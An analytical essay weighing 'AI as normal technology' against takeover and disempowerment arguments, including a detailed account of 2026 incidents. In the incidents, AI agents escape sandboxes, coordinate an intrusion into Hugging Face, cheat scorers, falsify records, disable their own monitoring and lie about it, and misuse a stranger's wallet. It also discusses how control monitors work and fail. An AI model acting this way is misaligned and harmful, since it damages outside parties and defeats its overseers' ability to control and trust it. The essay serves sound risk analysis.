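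Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that access is not the same as use. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Much of this dispute is about what counts as using AI, and all these figures are now old.

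The AI Futures Project argues more convincingly that hospitals and law firms hardly matter to the danger it describes. In its scenario, the important users are AI companies, governments and militaries. AI companies can use a new model the day they finish it, and few regulations stop them. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is classified. This omission is serious because competing armed forces have strong reasons to accept risks that a hospital would refuse.

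Slow adoption also does little to stop criminals. In May 2026, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's view of jobs but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of adopting AI across an organization. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

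Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly hopeful that AI will help defenders more than attackers. Programs that search software for security flaws have been better than people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these programs because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect a rough transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids at risk. Their hope is reasonable for cybersecurity, where a company can repair a flaw after an attack. It is less reassuring for pathogens, because one successful release could do enormous damage before anyone prepared a defense.

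### Capability is not the same as power

Many arguments about superintelligence start from a scale of intelligence, with mice near the bottom, humans higher up and AI far above. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this scale. They think what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that humans owe their power to tools rather than better brains. People in 2026 have roughly the same brains as people 10,000 years ago but vastly more power. They see AI as another tool, so they think the right comparison is between AI on its own and people with AI.

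Narayanan and Kapoor add that extra intelligence helps little with some tasks. Nobody can call a fair coin toss correctly more than half the time, however fast their computer is. They think forecasting world politics is closer to coin tossing than to chess, because much of the error in forecasts comes from chance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

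The AI Futures Project accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to put them at the human level. It argues that people in 1980 would have named professional pundits as the best possible forecasters, but researchers later found ordinary people who did better. It also recommends a spoof paper that purports to prove that no machine can be larger than a human, since "large" might mean height, weight or volume. The spoof's point is that a jumbo jet is larger than a human by any sensible measure, and an AI could be more capable in the same obvious way.

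Narayanan and Kapoor reply that, in their account, human ability rises with better tools, including AI, so human forecasters may keep up with machines. This makes their prediction more plausible but less comforting, because a team that keeps up only by passing on its software's recommendations has given up much of the judgment, even though people still hold the positions.

The prediction about persuasion looks weak. In a 2025 experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues paid people to answer quiz questions while a persuader, either a human or a language model, tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. The human persuaders earned more if they succeeded. The model was more persuasive in both directions, and people it steered towards wrong answers earned less money. The human persuaders were not professionals and little was at stake in each answer, but the model still got people to act against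 their own interests more often than humans who were paid to succeed.

Persuasion matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on limits outside the AI system. A model can't launch a missile if nobody connects it to one. But a very persuasive AI might get someone to connect it, so withholding power from a capable AI protects us only as long as people can refuse what it asks.

### Control without alignment

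Narayanan and Kapoor rely almost entirely on oversight rather than alignment. Auditors can test a system before release and periodically afterwards, and monitoring software can alert a person when something unusual happens. *AI as Normal Technology* also lists circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically, and the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires.

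"AI as Normal Technology" uses phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords, to explain why a well-behaved model is not enough. A model asked to write a polite email from a bank can't tell whether the user works for the bank. It would need a lot of private information about the user to find out, which would create new security risks. Spam filters and secure browsers are better at stopping phishing because they act where the attack happens.

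This argument is good for misuse, where the AI does what a person asked, but weaker for misalignment. The AI Futures Project contrasts ordinary computer security with the work of a spy agency, which can't rely on passwords because some of its employees may be working for the enemy. If the AI system that monitors other AI systems is misaligned, it may help them. The group agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human level, and in its scenario a mediocre control system gives humanity more time. But it doubts that control will work on systems far more capable than the people running them.

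Narayanan and Kapoor expect the AI industry to deal with accidents as other industries do, by testing a system on small tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a machine that took commands too literally would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. The AI Futures Project points to July 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI released an untested update to its chatbot Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" on a website with hundreds of millions of users. The incident shows that a large company may skip the tests. It also fits the view that AI is a normal technology, because the failure was public and the company took the chatbot down within hours.

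Gradual testing should catch clumsy systems, but perhaps not ones that hide their aims. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They mean that the true risk may be zero, and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the risk from asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth before further measurements ruled out the danger.

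The comparison is fair, but the astronomers kept measuring because the risk was worth checking. The AI Futures Project makes a similar point about COVID-19. In early March 2020, some people dismissed the possibility of a global pandemic because the prediction relied on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread. That uncertainty was a reason to both investigate and prepare.

In November 2025 the two sides published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a list of points on which they agree. Both sides say that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions. They still disagree about whether control can work permanently or only until AI becomes much more capable than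 people.

### What the record of 2026 supports

The economy has so far behaved much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Thompson noted in May 2026 that growth was average, American unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. National averages can hide losses among particular groups, such as young people looking for a first job, but these figures are hard to reconcile with a sudden collapse in demand for human work.

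The evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is mixed. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic measured this itself, and code is only one part of research. To use invented figures, if programming takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole project becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8), or about 1.8, times as fast. Even instant programming would only double the speed, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. If AI sped up 90 percent of the work eightfold, the project would go about 4.7 times as fast.

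Both sides expected something like this. They say in their joint article that automating one part of AI research will leave other parts as bottlenecks, but they disagree about what happens when few bottlenecks remain. Kirgis and colleagues tested some of the hardest remaining work in July 2026, when they gave AI agents research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor list an essay on these case studies titled *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The two cases show what agents did in mid-2026 but little about how long the limit will last.

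The company says that AI has not yet fully designed its own successor and that this is not inevitable, but that it could happen sooner than most institutions are prepared for. This possibility challenges the view that AI is a normal technology more than any single test result does. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because a better design can't remove bottlenecks in the outside world, such as the time it takes to run an experiment or persuade a regulator. They admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

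Proponents of the normal view, which critics sometimes call untestable, have agreed on a test. Their view will have failed if, within the next decade, AI is in use that can do virtually everything top humans can do, faster and more cheaply. Nothing so far meets that description. They had earlier written that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind, because their claims are about AI's effects on society and not the pace of invention. The security incidents of 2026, which the next section examines, bear more directly on their confidence that people can control AI.

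### RAND's study of extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss how people would keep control of AI. In 2025 three researchers at RAND, an American organization known for national security work, asked whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* why the question interested him. Pandemics and nuclear war seemed to him more tangible concerns than AI doom.

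In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for scenarios that would disprove it. They did not count disasters that left survivors, and they did not estimate a probability of extinction.

| Route | Finding | Main obstacle |
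|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The team found no plausible way for it to kill everyone | People are too numerous and spread out, and some would probably survive a nuclear winter |
| Engineered pathogens | Extinction is possible but extremely hard to achieve | Isolated groups would survive, and the AI would have to reach them too |
| Geoengineering | Ordinary global warming would leave survivors, but far more potent greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable | Someone would have to manufacture huge amounts of these gases without being stopped |

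A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, so an AI would need several pathogens or some other way to kill the survivors. In a summary of the study, ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* calls climate change an unlikely route to extinction and pandemics a bigger threat. This is right about ordinary warming but leaves out the potent greenhouse gases that kept geoengineering on the team's list.

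The RAND researchers also concluded that, in all three cases, an AI would need to have the aim of causing extinction, control key physical systems such as weapons or chemical plants, persuade people to help while hiding the plan, and keep running after the people who maintained it were dead. These requirements make a sudden accidental extinction very unlikely and give people several chances to notice and interfere. Vermeer favors stronger safety measures and opposes shutting down AI research.

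This is useful evidence against the claim that a hostile AI would easily wipe us out, but it covers only extinction. The team would not have counted a nuclear war that only a few communities survived, even if they could never rebuild, or the permanent disempowerment that Carlsmith warns of.

The method is also limited to dangers people can describe today, and the team examined three known routes. Critics can appeal to technologies that nobody has invented, but that argument can't be checked either. The study doesn't rule out extinction, and it doesn't estimate whether the probability is closer to one in ten or one in a million.

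### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Other skeptics are concerned mainly with how talk of extinction affects public debate. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, calls this talk a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks it very unlikely that AI will destroy humanity, and says that focusing on the idea distracts from current problems such as biased systems and false information.

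*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) restates this objection as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second is that these effects distract people from the harm AI does today.

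They found little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. Executives have always influenced the rules for their own industries, and tobacco and energy companies used that influence to play down risks. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts.

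One example cannot settle the matter, and California passed its law on catastrophic risk the following year. Swoboda and colleagues also cite Google searches and continued funding for AI ethics groups, which are rough measures of attention. The AI Futures Project notes that Microsoft reported over 400 people working on responsible AI in 2024, and estimates that all companies together employed about 125 researchers on alignment and existential risk. The 125 figure is a guess based on a 2022 projection, but if it is roughly right, work on existential risk had not crowded out other work at the companies.

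Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible, because a legislature has limited time and a research budget can be spent only once. An official may have to choose between checking a welfare algorithm for bias and monitoring a future superintelligence. Mitchell is also right that biased systems have already harmed people, whose claims don't depend on a forecast. A reader can accept this and give present harms more money without lowering their estimate of the probability of extinction, because a distracting claim can still be true. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan, who is very skeptical about sudden change, said that existential threats are a valid worry and that he is glad people study them.

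### How ordinary harms could add up

The distraction argument assumes that present harms and existential risks are separate. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) by distinguishing decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms. These weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

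For example, fake videos might make people distrust the news, automated fraud might make them distrust banks, and surveillance might make them afraid to complain. If hackers then shut down the power supply, people may ignore official instructions and withdraw their savings, and the government may respond with force. A healthy society could manage each problem alone, but together they become dangerous because each one damages the institutions people would use to deal with the others.

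Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to cause many of the same harms, such as worsening inequality, eroding trust and helping authoritarian governments, but they rank these risks below the existential level. Kasirzadeh argues that checking each harm separately can't justify that ranking. But a long list of harms doesn't show that they will combine. Wars, depressions and epidemics have often hit the same country within a few years, and most of those countries recovered. Anyone who calls accumulated harms existential has to explain what would stop people from recovering.

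Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues offer such an explanation in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they could not function without them. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can strike, refuse orders or rebel. Cultures need people to pass on their ideas, so a culture that destroys its members tends to die out. Laws and elections also protect people, but they are easier to defend when these systems need people.

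AI could weaken this protection without anyone intending it. If machines do most of the work, wages make up a smaller part of the economy, and companies have less reason to produce what ordinary households want. If a government collects most of its taxes from a few AI companies and uses machines for policing, it loses less by ignoring its citizens. This already happens in some states that live on oil revenue, where rulers can more easily deny taxpayers a say because they don't depend on them. In culture, AI systems could write most of what people read and become many people's closest companions, while other AI systems choose what spreads.

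These changes would also reinforce one another. A company that grows rich from automation can pay for lobbying and media campaigns, which lead to laws that favor more automation. A government that tried to slow down, or a company that kept its human staff, might fall behind its rivals. People could therefore lose influence step by step, even though each step seemed sensible to whoever took it.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require any AI system to seek power, which is an important difference from Carlsmith's argument, and so Thorstad's objections to power-seeking don't apply. Every system could do exactly what its owner asked, and oversight of individual systems would find nothing wrong. Gradual disempowerment therefore doesn't fit neatly among the survival stories, because humanity could lose control even if alignment and oversight both worked as designed.

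People might live comfortably on payments from a government they could no longer influence. That would still be an existential catastrophe if humanity had permanently lost the ability to choose a much better future.

### Would institutions notice in time?

Slow change gives people time to react. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, once made a similar point about a much faster disaster, asking whether humans wouldn't notice AI causing their extinction and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues examine a fuller version of this argument, in which humanity passes several checkpoints before it is in serious danger. One checkpoint is a fully automated economy. Until then, AI depends on people for power, chips and repairs, and people can still change course.

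History partly supports this objection. Factories made many workers poor and sick in the nineteenth century, but governments eventually limited working hours, banned child labor and gave more people the vote. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. If they are right, people will keep their bargaining power long enough to write new rules.

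Swoboda and colleagues reply that checkpoints after the arrival of superintelligence are unreliable, because such a system could deceive people or acquire resources without their help. Gradual disempowerment needs a different reply, because it involves no escaped superintelligence. In that case, people might notice the problem but be unable to correct it. Nineteenth-century workers won reforms partly because their strikes stopped factories, but a strike wouldn't stop production if machines were already doing the strikers' work. The institutions that would have to correct the problem would also be losing their reasons to listen to these people.

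Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of American government supports part of this reply. They write that decades of added procedures and veto points have left the federal government bad at ordinary policymaking. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of this debate support, such as transparency and independent audits. If a government can't pass rules that most experts want while its citizens still have plenty of leverage, it is unlikely to do better after its citizens have lost that leverage.

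But Kulveit and colleagues probably tie people's political influence too closely to whether they are needed. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway stayed a democracy when it became rich from oil in the 1970s. It already had strong democratic institutions, and it later put much of the money into a public fund. Many other oil states had weaker institutions when the money arrived, and their citizens gained much less control over it. These examples are not a close match for AI, because Norway still needed its workers, but they suggest that voting rights, public ownership and limits on surveillance are much easier to establish while governments and companies still depend on people.

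## Weighing the accidents so far

An accident is ordinary if people can recover from it and learn from it. With AI they have to learn quickly, because a company that takes a year to understand a failure may by then be running far more capable systems than the one that failed. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers without anyone telling them to. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a long task, choosing its own steps and using software tools.

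What has happened since can be read as evidence either that the harm was limited and OpenAI is correcting the causes, as airlines do after a crash, or that the same kind of failure keeps recurring in more capable systems.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The victim, Hugging Face, runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to a routine test of how well its models could attack software. To measure their full ability, OpenAI ran them without many of the safeguards it uses for customers. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, but the agents found security flaws that let them reach the internet and turned an internal service into a message board. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

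OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning for six days. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

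Many of these agents had been given impossible exercises. They had found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but they believed an automatic scorer would check their method. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never installed that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Volný's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* (2026) reports that the cleanup took Hugging Face's security team two weeks, according to California's later lawsuit. The damage to this one company was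 serious but far below California's legal threshold for a catastrophe.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and cut off the agents on July 13. It called in law enforcement and announced the attack on July 16. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face did not know then who was responsible. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI's security team saw unusual activity on its own network on July 19 and connected it to the attack on July 20, nine days after the agents first got in.

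Hugging Face's response supports the hopeful reading, because within about three days defenders had contained hundreds of AI agents that could attack without rest. OpenAI had built the agents and was supposed to be supervising them, but it found out about the attack after Hugging Face did, which supports the less hopeful reading.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led staff to find similar activity, but they advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents caused an outage, and OpenAI rebuilt the service they had been misusing. It restarted the tests on July 7, and by the next day the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

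OpenAI accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of these signs. It had repaired the service without understanding that the agents were working together. Companies in other industries make similar mistakes, so this alone does not make AI special, but the fault developed differently. OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring program rates a model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training reinforced it. Unlike a missed crack in one aircraft, which doesn't make the next aircraft more likely to crack, cheating that the scoring program misses can make a model more likely to cheat again.

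OpenAI already had tools that would probably have helped. It used automatic monitors elsewhere to read its models' written reasoning, but had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that the monitors it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. These are OpenAI's own estimates, made when it knew what to look for, but they support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ordinary precautions can help a lot.

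### Did the agents seek power?

The incident also gives some evidence on Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence. The agents collected passwords and administrator rights, and some abandoned their own exercises to gather access for the group. Nobody had given them that goal. Thorstad distinguishes between power being useful to an agent and the agent actually pursuing it, and these agents did pursue a kind of power. But they did so to pass a test, and nothing in the reports suggests that they sought lasting control over people. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted in Fortune (2026), said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

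The agents' reasoning is more worrying. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway. In a case OpenAI describes, one agent hesitated because it had no permission to attack a real company, but then treated another agent's post of "GO" with a six-minute deadline as authorization. The model in the conversation Thorstad reported also recognized that a harmful plan was wrong, but that recognition did not stop most of the agents in this attack.

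A few did refuse and left the message board on ethical grounds, and others took steps to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be unusually persistent, then given it impossible tasks with few safeguards. The incident is therefore good evidence for giving Carlsmith's premise about the difficulty of alignment a higher probability than someone convinced by Thorstad might. It is weaker evidence of how often a model with normal safeguards would behave this way.

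Wijk and colleagues also found falsified results in about 7 percent of the roughly 1,300 records they examined, where an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. All the cases they found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people, but better forgeries would have been harder to find. OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation and could remove non-public information, and the researchers had to use unreliable AI agents to read most of the material. They did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

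### From one pause to the next

OpenAI locked away the research model. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that the company had also paused frontier training. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On August 26 OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run. It also moved staff to safety work and extended its monitors to training and tests that involve its more capable models and software tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must now stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. These changes were costly and aimed at the actual causes, as the hopeful reading predicts.

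On September 20, another research model escaped, using a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI caught this escape much faster than the July one, and nobody has reported comparable damage. But it happened less than four weeks after the company published its account of what it had fixed.

Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was allowed to do. Optimists can point out that OpenAI found the fault before customers could use the model, and pessimists that a newer model still had the fault after two months of urgent work. Both are right, but the second point matters more for what happens later, because tests only help while they can find the fault.

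Before restarting training on October 1, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defenses. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that they escaped their sandboxes and reached the internet through flaws it had not known about. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no easy way for agents to escape without its monitors detecting them.

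Two days after the restart, an agent doing repair work turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. On October 6, OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed monitoring from a program and then falsely told the user that it hadn't. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers both cases. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agents had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission, and that OpenAI said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". Neither case caused known harm, but both matter because OpenAI's main improvement since July was better monitoring.

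Outside checks have found weaknesses too. METR and Redwood Research said on October 22 that an earlier review had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

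Older incidents also kept coming to light. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had rated two of the latest four "critical". All four dated from June. In one, an agent spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet to buy something it needed for its task. In another, an agent asked to look for public information entered an organization's internal system and downloaded 147,451 rows of private data. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026), the source of these details, counted 19 incidents on OpenAI's public list by then. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, though it still considers Hugging Face the worst case.

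California sued OpenAI on November 16. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that every major AI developer has the same problem and that the suit singles it out. The court has not yet tested the allegation. Also in November, OpenAI agreed to let four outside research groups study its internal systems. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that OpenAI can still withhold some material and that one of the groups may examine only models agreed on in advance.

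### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's reply has some support. On July 30 Anthropic announced that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations during security tests. The company found the break-ins in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026).

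Claude's actions were more excusable than those of OpenAI's agents, which got around a barrier. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the test and connected it to the real internet.

Poor security explains only part of these incidents. In August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave one Claude model internet access and reported that the model had taken a series of unauthorized actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's own incidents partly to poor security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. OpenAI's agents had much the same faults. METR had documented 44 incidents across the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging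 Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, so the problem is not confined to one company's methods.

Anthropic's first search missed a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. After finding it in August, the company searched about 481 million records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), software picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the search found nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about how common such break-ins are, but Anthropic used its own model to look for its own models' misconduct.

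### Are developers catching failures sooner?

The delay between an incident and its discovery is a more direct test of learning than the number of incidents.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer identified it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January | August | About seven months |
| Three of the four OpenAI incidents disclosed in October | June | August or September | One to four months |
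| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | Nine days |
| OpenAI research model's internet access | September 20 | The same day, judging by the length of the pause | Under a day |

The delays get shorter, as we would expect if companies were learning, but the table includes only incidents that somebody has found. If an agent did something in September that takes seven months to discover, it won't appear in the table until April 2027. The recent figures will therefore look better than they should until companies finish searching their records.

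The same problem makes the number of incidents hard to interpret. OpenAI disclosed many cases in the autumn because it was searching harder. Most of them had happened in May or June, so the disclosures aren't evidence that its agents were getting worse.

My reading of the evidence is that OpenAI has become quicker at catching escapes but has not learned to prevent them.

That may be enough while an escaped agent does limited damage and people can shut it down, but it would not be for a system that could do irreversible harm in its first few hours. One of the three investigators, writing for the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That prediction depends on the next serious failure being much worse, as in the no-second-try argument, and the smaller failures since July are some evidence against it.

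### Deliberate misuse

A company that corrects its own models also can't stop people from deliberately causing harm with another developer's model. OpenAI expects other models, including some that anyone can download, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. Criminals could then attempt similar attacks on purpose, and no developer could pause a model they had already downloaded.

The best experiment so far on AI and biological weapons is somewhat reassuring. In a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory work, some with help from mid-2025 language models and some without. About four people in the AI group completed the work (5.2 percent), compared with about five in the other group (6.6 percent).

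With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that AI help doubled a novice's chance of succeeding. It also tested beginners, who are not the people most likely to succeed, and models that are now more than a year old. No comparable trial of 2026 models had appeared by early October. The result is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot from 2025 could turn an amateur into a bioweapons maker, but we can't infer much from it about what a trained biologist could do with a newer model.

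Anthropic addressed the second case in its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5. It judged that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is compatible with the trial's finding, because the trial concerned beginners and Anthropic was mainly worried about experts. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and its judgment applies only to that model. Learning from failure is a much weaker protection here than in computer security, because the first failure could be an epidemic.

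### Two inferences to avoid

Several of Carlsmith's premises separate the attack on Hugging Face from the end of humanity, including damage of more than $1 trillion and people's permanent loss of power. The attack is evidence about some of these steps but almost none about others. People who conclude from the agents' escape that "we are all going to die" usually haven't considered what would stop people from switching the agents off, as OpenAI did.

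Suppose someone starts with Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 percent and thinks the events of 2026 were twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Their estimate should rise to 9.5 percent. If they think the events were five times as likely, it should rise to 21 percent. If they are more impressed by the response to them and think the events were only half as likely, it should fall to 2.6 percent. People can argue about the right ratio, but moving from 5 percent to near-certainty would take a far larger ratio than a limited break-in can justify.

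A lack of deaths so far doesn't show that AI is safe. Suppose none of the 80 failures California alleges caused a death. If each had the same independent chance of killing someone, that chance could be as high as 3.7 percent, or about 1 in 27, and still be consistent with the record at the 95 percent confidence level. Future failures may also be more dangerous, since most of these agents were in tests and had no control over anything that could kill people. An agent that behaved the same way in a hospital network or a power grid would have far more opportunity to do harm.

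## Reading forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive

The later much more capable AI systems arrive, the more time developers have to correct the faults in the systems of 2026. Forecasts of that arrival range from 2027 to beyond the end of the century. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about the future and partly because they are answering different questions. Readers also often take a single year from a forecast that covered many.

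### What a single year means

A single date in a forecast, such as 2050, is usually a median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50 percent chance of having happened. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a fuller forecast. It defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and puts the chance of it at 25 percent by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. Shortening this to "AGI in 2034" leaves out the 25 percent chance that it comes by 2027 and the 25 percent chance that it comes after 2045 or never.

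Like most such forecasts, this one has a long tail of later dates. The probability takes seven years to rise from 25 to 50 percent and another eleven to reach 75 percent, because AI can't arrive in the past but could be delayed indefinitely. For the same reason, the most likely year is often earlier than the median.

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, advises people to report a forecast as two dates with their probabilities instead of a single date. The group's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* summarizes one set of answers as a 20 percent chance that full automation becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. Two dates are harder to remember than one, but readers are less likely to mistake them for a deadline.

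### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers four times about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that science continues without major disruption, so if there is a war or a ban on research, such machines could arrive later than they forecast.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% year | Years away at the time |
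|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 authors at the same two conferences | 2059 | 37 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading venues | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 authors from six leading venues | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the questions hardly changed between the first two surveys. They also changed little in the third, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes. AI Impacts did not publish the fourth survey until September 2026. The fourth survey's results given here come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

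Between 2016 and the end of 2024, the wait that researchers predicted shortened by 27 years. Eight of those years had passed, and the other 19 came from researchers moving the date earlier. The date moved most between 2022 and 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI Impacts also expanded its survey from two venues to six in that period, so some of the change may come from the new respondents, but the date moved another five years earlier in 2024.

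An older survey gave almost the same date as the first of these. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled et al., 2025) cites it from work that the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh published in 2018. About 300 experts put the chance that AI would think like humans at 50 percent by 2062 and 90 percent by 2220. The forecast is now mainly of historical interest because it predates modern language models. Even then, the 2062 date alone was a poor summary of what the experts believed, because the two dates are 158 years apart.

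The newest survey has weaknesses too. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 researchers, and only about 10 percent replied. They replied more than 18 months before publication and long before the incidents of 2026. AI Impacts also thinks its sample has too few people from frontier companies, which publish less research than they used to.

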